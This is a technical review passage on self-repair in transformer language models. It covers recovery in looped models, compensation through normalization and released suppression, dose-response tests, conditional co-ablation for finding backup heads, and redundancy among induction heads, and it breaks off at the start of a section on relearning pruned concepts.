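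A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. This gives it a way to recover that ordinary transformers lack. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. They ablated directions in the residual stream rather than components. For each question, they found the direction that represents the concept it asks about and removed it from the middle layers. They then counted how many previously correct answers remained correct.

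| Removed from Ouro | Passes affected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One concept direction | 2, 3 and 4 | 71% |
| One concept direction | 2 only | 100% |
| Ten directions | 2 only | 14% |

When Wang and Reid removed one direction in the second pass only, the later passes rebuilt it and every answer stayed intact. The later passes could not make up for the removal of the ten directions that best reconstructed the model's state at that point. The number of directions alone does not explain the damage, because removing ten directions for random tokens left at least 87% of answers intact.

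The recovery is visible from pass to pass. In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another during the second pass to push the model toward a different answer. In the trials where this failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 after that pass and 44 after the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

The layers that first computed the concept are still intact and compute it again from what remains of the prompt, which is different from a backup head taking over. To remove the concept reliably, a researcher has to remove it on every remaining pass.

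Huginn, another looped model, rebuilds its content from a different source, the encoded prompt. It runs a block of four layers repeatedly (16 times in this study) and receives the encoded prompt again on each pass. When Wang and Reid cut off that input halfway through, the median rank of the answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within a single pass and soon reached chance. The model was recomputing the content from the prompt on each pass, although the content had seemed to persist through all 16. This recovery also has a limit, since removing ten directions near the end eliminated all 28 correct answers, while removing them a few passes earlier left 27 of the 28.

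Looping doesn't make a model robust in general. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that fully looped models were less robust to interventions on their layers than an ordinary baseline. A model with a looped block in the middle and separate layers at each end was as robust as the baseline.

### Damaged weights and damaged input

Some recent studies of recovery don't remove any components. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, leaves every component running but makes its output less accurate. Gupta and colleagues quantized ten of the name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the name margin fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up for about 68% of the loss. They deliberately chose a poor quantization method, so these figures show little about how much quantization harms a model in practice.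 But the figures do show that compensation doesn't depend on the abnormal state that complete ablation creates.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted the input instead of ablating the model. They trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. Although the models had seen only clean sequences in training, a 10-layer one still gave the right answer half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After further training on half-corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted, and its performance on clean input barely fell. This kind of recovery therefore does not require training on damage, but such training can strengthen it greatly. Dropout may likewise strengthen self-repair without being required for it, but these results do not establish that.

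To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck restored the clean internal values one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The effect shifted between positions in the same order in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, tested on ordinary questions.

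Garg and Beck call recovering from a corrupted prompt "related but distinct" from self-repair. Ablation disables part of the model, whereas corruption removes part of the prompt and leaves the model intact. The remaining numbers in a sequence often still determine the answer, so a model can recover without any component taking on a new role.

They also ablated up to all eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model while it processed corrupted sequences. Averaged over the layers they tried, accuracy stayed close to what it was without the ablation. They take this to mean that recovery does not depend on the heads of any one layer. But this test is an ablation too, so self-repair could have hidden the contribution of the heads they removed.

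## Compensation through normalization and released suppression

A logit can recover after an ablation without another component taking over the ablated component's function. The ablation may shrink the number that the final normalization divides by, which enlarges every remaining contribution. It may also remove the signal that caused a later component to lower the answer's logit.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

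The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the final normalization can respond. Let r be the final residual stream, w the direction that raises the correct token's logit, and S the size that normalization divides by. Leaving out constant terms, the logit is (w·r)/S. Ablation changes the head's output by Δh and changes S to S′, so

new logit = (w·r + w·Δh) / S′

Here w·r is S times the old logit. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the original scale, so w·Δh is S times the change in the head's direct effect. Substituting both and subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

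change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (old logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If ablation removes the 0.5 and the normalization divisor S stays the same, the logit falls to 9.5. If S also shrinks by 2%, the logit falls only to 9.5/0.98 ≈ 9.69, so normalization makes up for about 38% of the loss. If S shrinks by 5%, the logit returns to 9.5/0.95 = 10. Such small changes in S matter because they rescale the whole logit, and the head supplied only a twentieth of it. A 5% drop is realistic, since Rushing and Nanda saw about that much when they zeroed one last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

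This kind of repair can restore a logit without restoring the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that they average zero, and a smaller S then multiplies them all by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a wrong token in the example has a logit of 9.8. Without the head, the right token's logit falls to 9.5, below the wrong token's. Dividing both by 0.95 gives 10.0 for the right token and 10.3 for the wrong one, so the right token's logit recovers completely but the model still gives the wrong answer.

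S tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions. Removing an output that points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. S fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing that logit.

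To estimate the effect's size across models, they added up the changes in all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the remaining self-repair to normalization. On each head's top 2% of tokens, normalization made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They advise treating this figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise amount, because they had to cap each token's percentage, which makes the average ambiguous. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, although the calculation divides by the direct effect. If the model repaired half of a direct effect, 30% of that direct effect would be 60% of the repair.

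Researchers can remove this effect by holding normalization at its values from the intact model during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in the name-completion circuit, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in importance they show after the name movers are ablated. The average growth for the other heads fell below zero. Normalization therefore contributes to the backup effect in that circuit but does not create it.

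### Suppression that stops when its target is gone

Released suppression, or anti-erasure, can produce a larger recovery. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, because the second depends on the first. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair even though the later component does less than before.

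Released suppression requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If a third component drives both, ablating the earlier one leaves the later one's −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

McGrath and colleagues had traced this effect to whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, took the tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so its total contribution didn't show the suppression by individual neurons.

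A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. Choosing the best neuron separately for each token inflates this figure, because some neuron will always move in the right direction by chance. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer shift slightly after an ablation, and that these changes largely cancel. The gains of the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, so released suppression does not explain how the other top neurons help.

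The neurons that help also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of words. If so, ablating one small set of neurons along with the head cannot prevent the repair in general.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the model with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a later component responds in proportion to the loss or switches on at some threshold. Rushing and Nanda found one proportional response in GPT-2 Medium. When they added a head's output back into its input at one, three and five times normal strength, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added.

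Ahmad and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether each statement in their matched true and false pairs was true. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, which they call the core. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement cut the margin by 53–57%.

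They then set the core to intermediate values. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

As before, the intact model is at 1, the midpoint, which carries no signal, is at 0, and the partner's value is at −1.

With the core held at a given dose, the researchers measured what a later unit contributed. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core's signal reversed to match, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is E(λ), which is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. It is a total effect, so it can detect units that are too far from the output for direct effects to be reliable. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line:

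E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the unit's contribution when the core supplies no signal. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through the unit. Units with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on, while those with a negative slope are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens.

The table gives the fitted line for one counterweight neuron in each model, in logits, averaged over true and false statements.

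| Neuron in | Intact (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Reversed signal (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

All four neurons still push against the correct verdict when the core's signal is absent, but less than before. If they push toward it at all, they do so only once the signal is at least partly reversed. When the signal is absent, then, these neurons compensate entirely by releasing suppression.

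Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that the core could influence. Most were single neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or directions from a matrix decomposition of the weights. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 units, 52 of which were counterweights. Of the 13 units that did not meet this standard, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

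They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each unit's range and explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. This accuracy depended on giving true and false statements separate values of own. With a single value, the lines for Mistral did worse than guessing each unit's average.

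Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion circuit, whose components other researchers had chosen. They applied doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by swapping the two names in a sentence, then measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. The count depends on the reference values used for the measurement. With the method from the true/false experiment, all ten heads pass, but the predictions for unseen doses are less accurate.

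### What a straight line can show

Ahmad and colleagues argue from this evidence that self-repair is the release of a fixed opposition that was present all along. The results count against one alternative, in which a component stays at its resting level until most of the signal has gone and then turns on abruptly, but they are weaker evidence that the response is truly linear.

The 68 units are those whose slopes differ from zero. The test for inclusion did not consider how well the line fitted, so a curved response could also pass. The new doses also lie between the ones used for fitting, where any smooth curve would make similar predictions. Ahmad and colleagues tried two alternatives to the line on the same data. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the chi-squared error by a factor of about four, and a quadratic curve reduced it by a factor of about six. The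 responses are therefore curved, but only slightly, since allowing for the curvature changes the slope by less than its standard error. Ahmad and colleagues conclude only that the line is a good first approximation.

Each point on a line averages hundreds of statement pairs, which could also make a response look straighter than it is. If a unit switched on abruptly for every pair, but at a different dose for each, the average could still rise smoothly. The lines therefore show a unit's average behaviour over many prompts, which may differ from its behaviour on any one of them.

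At doses outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levels off and the linear law fails for most units. Ordinary ablations often produce such doses. Mean ablation of name mover 9.6 does so on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the irregular results of earlier studies to these uncontrolled doses, but for many prompts their explanation applies the law to doses where it no longer holds.

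A unit's slope also depends on which other components are free to respond. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response until Ahmad and colleagues applied the same swap to head 10.7. The response of 11.10 then became nearly straight, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. While 10.7 was free to respond, it had absorbed most of the change that would have reached 11.10. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether a unit's own activation changes with the dose or later components use it differently.

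A unit can fit the law well and still offset little of the loss in verdict margin. In Llama, the slopes of all 18 counterweights add up to about 0.1 logits per unit of dose, while the margin falls by about 1.0. This total is rough because adding slopes ignores interactions between units. In Gemma, the neuron in the table alone has a slope of −0.73, and the margin falls by about 1.3. The known counterweights could offset a large part of the loss in Gemma but only a small part in Llama.

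The choice of task and units also limits how widely the law applies. A dose requires a second prompt that reverses the answer. True/false statements provide one, but most ordinary text has no natural opposite. Ahmad and colleagues read the verdict at a single token, on pairs the model already judged correctly, and did not test longer generated answers. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes those units and not the models in general.

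### Two different figures for normalization

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of compensation to normalization and Rushing and Nanda attribute 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Rushing and Nanda divide the rescaling of the whole logit by the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues estimate how much of the change in a single later neuron's contribution the rescaling could explain.

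Both figures can be right about the same model. In the example where S shrinks by 2%, rescaling restores 38% of the ablated head's contribution. The same rescaling changes a later neuron's contribution from −0.1 to −0.102. Rescaling can't make a negative contribution positive, so if the neuron actually moves to +0.1, normalization explains none of that change and slightly opposes it.

The interventions also affect the residual stream differently. Ablation usually reduces its norm, while reversing a signal replaces the old output with a new one and may increase the norm. Ahmad and colleagues measured S in three of their models and found that it sometimes rose with the dose. Their 4.5% share comes from an extreme reversal, at λ = −7, and the highest share within the range where the law holds was 0.6%. They state that neither result carries over to ablations that delete a component's output,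 the kind Rushing and Nanda studied. Normalization therefore remains a separate source of self-repair, and the release of counterweights cannot be the whole explanation.

### Recruitment or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant components that are recruited when the name movers are lost. Ahmad and colleagues hold that these heads always respond to the name movers, and that ablation only makes the response visible. The gradual hand-off that Gong and colleagues measured fits both accounts. If the heads always respond with a fixed slope, their response should grow in proportion to the loss, but recruitment can also be gradual.

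Freezing the backup heads at the outputs they have in the intact model doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because it prevents both a backup head from taking over the lost function and a suppressing head from suppressing less.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because a counterweight need not oppose the answer. Name mover 10.0 supports the right name in the intact model, yet it has a negative slope in Ahmad and colleagues' test because it contributes more when the other two name movers weaken. One Mistral neuron (number 4907 in layer 24) fits the usual description of a backup even better. Its own term is +0.095 and its slope is −0.093. In the intact model, the two nearly cancel and the neuron contributes about 0.002. Once the core's signal is gone, it contributes 0.095. The neuron appears to be dormant until it is recruited, but the slope of its fitted line is the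 same throughout.

The accounts differ more over the heads most likely to be backups. Of the four that resemble name movers, head 9.0 is in the same layer as the core and so cannot respond to it. Head 10.10 has a slope of only −0.02, and the slopes of heads 10.1 and 10.6 are not reliably different from zero under the main method. Yet when Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name movers, the direct effect of the backup heads as a group roughly tripled. One possible reason is that the name movers still copy a name after the names are exchanged. If the backup heads respond partly to a signal that some name has already been copied, that signal would be the same in both sentences and would not vary with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out changes common to both prompts. Zero ablation also removes the part of the name movers' output that is common to both,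 so it could trigger a response that the dose experiment would miss.

Standing opposition exists in undamaged models. Patrawala and colleagues found that the strength of each layer's correction rises roughly in line with what the previous layer wrote. The next layer almost completely reverses that contribution in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller set, much like counterweights and relays at the scale of whole layers. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its pretraining, had appeared by 21%, and grew stronger after that. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found their main counterweights in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning. Neither result suggests that the opposition arose to protect against damage. Counterweights can also exist without the layer-wide pattern, since GPT-2 lacks it but has counterweights in its name-completion circuit.

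None of this rules out true recruitment. The clearest case would be a component that has almost no slope while the upstream signal is near its normal strength but contributes substantially once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component would contradict their account and that their experiments do not rule one out. Gong and colleagues prove that one can construct a model with a perfectly dormant backup, but the backup heads in GPT-2 Small already contribute before any ablation.

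## Finding components that matter only after others are removed

Ablating components one at a time can reveal a backup only if it already performs part of the function. If a component becomes active only after another is removed, neither may appear to matter when ablated alone.

### A two-component example

Take a model whose output y depends on two components, a and b:

y = a + (1 − a)b

Both components are active, so a = b = 1. The second term is the backup's contribution, which is zero when a is 1.

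| Removed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 1 |

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In this example it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change, don't reveal it either, because the gradient is 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b, and both are zero here.

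Multiplying out the formula gives y = a + b − ab, which stays the same if a and b are swapped. If a and b can only be on or off, this is the earlier A-or-B circuit, in which both components always do the same job. Measuring only the output therefore cannot distinguish a dormant backup from a redundant copy, or identify which of the two components is the backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method for finding such components, which they call conditional co-ablation. It starts from a primary set S, a group of components that a researcher already knows to be important. In the name-completion circuit, S is the three name movers. The method then has five steps:

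1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and record the effect, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits, z(S).
4. Ablate each candidate along with the primary set and record the further effect, δ(u|S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown.

The score in the last step is

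growth = E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u))

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities alone, so it counts as zero. Nobody has to specify the right answer, because E covers the whole vocabulary.

In the two-component example, removing b has no effect while a is present and an effect of 1 after a is removed, so b gets a high score. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. Scoring every head on one GPU takes about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

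The subtraction makes the method poorly suited to finding released suppression, where a negative head contributes to self-repair by suppressing the right name less. Suppose ablating such a head changes the right name's logit by 1.0 in the intact model, but by only 0.2 once the name movers are ablated. If size is the square of the change, the head scores 0.04 − 1 = −0.96 and drops to the bottom of the ranking.

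Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about the method. One states that measurements of individual components in the intact model can be insufficient. There is a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n that have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, but for which

E(δ(b)) = E(δ(n)) = 0, while E(δ(b|S)) > 0 and E(δ(n|S)) = 0

The proof essentially adds n, an active component that never affects the output, to the two-component example. Any score based only on those three measurements must rank b and n equally. The proposition does not cover scores that compare components with one another in the intact model.

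The other proposition describes what the change in a candidate's effect contains:

δ(u|S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R and u), summed over every non-empty subset R of S

I(T) is the interaction among the components in T, meaning the part of their joint effect that no smaller group of them accounts for. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: the candidate's interaction with each name mover, with each pair, and with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures the total without measuring each term, but terms with opposite signs can cancel. The equation explains what the method measures, but it isn't evidence that real models have backups, because it holds for any model.

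### Testing the method on known backup heads

Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 Small using ordinary single ablation and conditional co-ablation, then checked where the eight documented backup heads fell in each ranking. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.941.

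The table compares several methods. Its last three columns use the top eight heads from each method. "Gap" is the average difference in the name margin between removing those eight heads and removing the documented backups, with the name movers ablated in both cases.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Documented backups in top eight | Margin loss when frozen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
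| Effect after removal only | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 | 2.70 |
| Random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.24 |

Measuring effects only after removing the name movers raises the score to 0.758, but it also picks out heads that already mattered in the intact model. Subtracting the effect in the intact model provides the rest of the gain. How the effect is measured matters less, since AtP*, a gradient method, reached 0.938 when the researchers compared its scores before and after the removal.

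They also tested whether any equally disruptive ablation would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular. Removing a single name mover gave 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. With only the three name movers removed, holding normalization fixed raised the score to 0.983.

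The ROC-AUC alone makes the method look more precise than it is, since even the top 20 heads include only six of the eight documented backups. Co-activation, which measures how closely the size of a head's output varies with that of the name movers across prompts, does almost as well without ablating anything. This is consistent with the proposition about intact models, because co-activation compares heads with one another. But it also means a high score against these labels doesn't show that ablation was necessary.

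Freezing the eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered the margin by 0.90, so they contribute to the repair. Freezing the eight from AtP* lowered it by more, although none of them is a documented backup, possibly because AtP* favours heads with large effects in the intact model. These may include the negative heads, and freezing those prevents them from reducing their suppression. A drop in the margin therefore shows that a set of heads helps with the repair, but not that the heads are backups.

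Conditional co-ablation comes closest to reproducing the effect of removing the documented backups, but the match is loose. Its average gap is 0.99, only modestly smaller than the 1.24 for random heads. That gap is large given that removing the name movers and documented backups together lowers the margin by 1.30.

### Tests on other heads and models

To test the method without relying on a list of known backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's contribution to the repair directly. With m as the model's performance,

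repair by u = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, u frozen)

The test covered four primary sets of heads: name movers, heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, heads that detect repeated tokens, and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Each set had three versions of the test, and growth correlated positively with repair in 11 of the 12 versions.

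The correlations were weak, however. The average rank correlation was +0.123, which corresponds to about 1.5% of the variation in rank.

| Heads removed | Rank correlation between growth and repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | +0.204 |
| Induction heads | +0.193 |
| Heads that steer away from the repeated name | +0.066 |
| Heads that detect repeated tokens | +0.030 |

The low figure for name movers is the most informative, because it comes from the same circuit as the 0.941. The method can rank eight labelled heads near the top and still rank the full set of heads poorly by how much each one repairs. Released suppression may partly explain this, since it counts as repair in the freezing test but can lower a head's growth score.

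They also tried the method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten others and measured how much worse each model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation did more damage than choosing them at random, by an average factor of 6.70. Qwen2.5-7B, where the factor was 22.46, raises that average a lot, and without Qwen it falls to 3.55.

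AtP* did slightly better on average, at 6.86, although it uses only the intact model. Any method that finds heads important for repetition can score well on this test, whether or not those heads were dormant. The test shows that the method selects important heads in many models, but it is weak evidence that those heads are backups.

### Correcting gradients for compensation

Conditional co-ablation needs two ablations for every candidate, whereas gradients can estimate the importance of every component from one forward and one backward pass. Attribution patching, the basic gradient method, multiplies a component's gradient by the change that ablation would cause in its output. It fails on the two-component example because both gradients are zero.

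GradDrop, the correction used in AtP*, fixes half of this problem. Let (1 − a)b be the output of a later layer. The gradient for a is then +1 from its own contribution and −1 from the later layer, whose output falls as a increases, so the two cancel. GradDrop runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the later layer, the +1 remains and a looks important. But the gradient for b is still 1 − a = 0. GradDrop can therefore reveal a component whose loss would be compensated, but not a fully dormant backup. This may be why it barely improved on basic attribution patching at finding the backup heads (0.665 against 0.650).

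*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that compensation can also occur inside a single attention head. A head turns its attention scores into weights that add up to one, so lowering the score of one position gives more weight to the others. Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

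The gradient for the score at position j is

gradient = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a position's attention weight and g is how strongly that weight affects the output. At the first position in the example, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. To correct it, Edin and colleagues calculate the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, so the position no longer looks irrelevant.

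Gradient Interaction Modifications makes two further corrections. It treats the size that normalization divides by as a constant, which removes compensation through rescaling. It also halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if q = 4x, k = 5x and x = 3, the product of q and k is 180. Setting x to zero would reduce the product by 180, but the unhalved gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the 180 once through q and again through k.

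With these corrections, the method achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, without specifying which component has failed. It can therefore detect that a component matters even when compensation hides its importance, but it does not identify which component would compensate for the loss of a particular one.

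Gradient scores can also be too high for redundant components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient scores with the effects of ablation in transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in some training runs. Gradient scores were too high for components in early layers, which had little effect when ablated alone, and too low for important ones in later layers.

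However, ablating the overrated components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. Their high gradient scores may be partly justified, because the components matter as a group. It is less clear how much they matter, since 14 times a very small loss can still be small.

### Circuits as logic gates

Another way to find hidden backups is to restore parts of a damaged model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Removing one input from a working OR gate doesn't reveal that the input matters, because the other is enough, but restoring that input after both have been removed does.

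| Gate | Output | One input removed | One input restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

The two components in the example form an OR gate, so restoring either one after both are removed reveals an effect that removing it alone would hide. Chen and colleagues run both the removal and restoration tests on every connection in a circuit. Connections that matter only when removed belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both tests belong to ADDER gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that were both necessary.

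Unlike conditional co-ablation, this approach doesn't require a researcher to know the primary set in advance. But unless the two tests use comparable thresholds, it will misclassify some ADDER gates as AND or OR gates. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small respond gradually, so they may not fit cleanly into any of the three types.

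Searches for the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour tend to leave out backups, because one path through an OR gate is enough. For example, a version of the name-completion circuit without backup or negative heads closely matched the full model.

### Redundancy among induction heads

Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are not self-repaired. However, larger joint ablations suggest that a model can still continue a repeated sequence without its most recognizable induction heads.

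Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a model's weights to estimate which heads can pass information to each other. For each pair, the estimate measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. Grouping the strongly connected heads of GPT-2 Small produced five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads.

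Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement on the second copy must come from the context. Mean ablation of different parts of the community removed the following shares of that improvement:

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 Small | Improvement lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| 1 previous-token head | 1.9% |
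| 24 other heads in the community | 13.5% |
| Those 25 heads together | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |

The previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and supplies information that induction heads use. Ablating it alone barely matters, and ablating the other 24 heads has a modest effect. Ablating all of them together does almost five times as much damage as the separate effects predict, which is the pattern of an OR gate.

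The 25 heads and the five induction heads show the opposite pattern. Their separate losses add up to 133.7%, but removing all 30 together causes a loss of only 94.7%. This fits an AND gate, in which the induction heads need information from earlier heads and losing either stage stops much of the copying. The same community therefore seems to contain both heads that can substitute for each other and heads that work in sequence, although the ablations do not trace the connections between them.

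The result is more striking in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the five most recognizable induction heads removed only 4.7% of the improvement, while ablating their whole community of 47 heads removed 93.4%. Random sets of 47 heads typically removed about 2%. The evidence from some of the other models is weaker because their control ablations also did a lot of damage. In GPT-Neo, for example, random sets removed 63.5% or 97.1%, depending on how Wang chose them.

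Wang treats the small loss in GPT-2 Medium as a sign of compensation, but it could have other causes. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 Small, so the top five may be a smaller share of its induction heads. The improvement also depends on prediction error, which can stay low even when the right token's logit drops sharply, if that token remains well ahead of the others.

These experiments show that the ability is redundant, but not that the remaining heads change their outputs when others are ablated. In the informal test on GPT-Neo described earlier, three heads became important after a fourth was ablated, although their outputs could not have changed. Conditional co-ablation would also give such heads high scores.

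Rushing and Nanda's impression of self-repair could be right even if copying survives the loss of several induction heads. To check, a researcher could ablate the five induction heads in GPT-2 Medium and freeze the other 42 heads in their community at the outputs they produce in the intact model. If copying collapsed, those 42 heads must have been changing their outputs in response to the loss. If it survived, their original outputs were probably already enough to support copying.

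## Where removed concepts return when the model is retrained

Retraining can restore a function that none of the surviving components performed. Lo and colleagues (2024) studied where in the network a removed concept returns. They used small models, and their figures support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

The experiments used three models trained to label the names in news text as people, places, organizations or miscellaneous. Two were DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, six-layer compressed versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the third was GPT-2 itself. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover only 12 layers, which matches GPT-2 Small.

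### Finding and pruning the neurons for place names

Judging by the paper's numbering, a "neuron" in this study is one of the 768 entries of the vector that each layer passes on, not a unit inside an MLP. The initial token vector counts as layer 0.

To find the neurons that respond to place names, Lo and colleagues gave each one a score:

score = |average activation on place names − average activation on other tokens|

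They ranked all the model's neurons by this score and pruned the top half (about 2,700 neurons in DistilBERT) by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the model on the same labelling task for eight epochs (passes through the training data), repeating the search during retraining.

Their main measure of location is saliency. They divided the ranked list into groups of 100 neurons and gave each group a value by its rank, with 1.0 for the top group. They counted a neuron as salient if its value was above 0.5.

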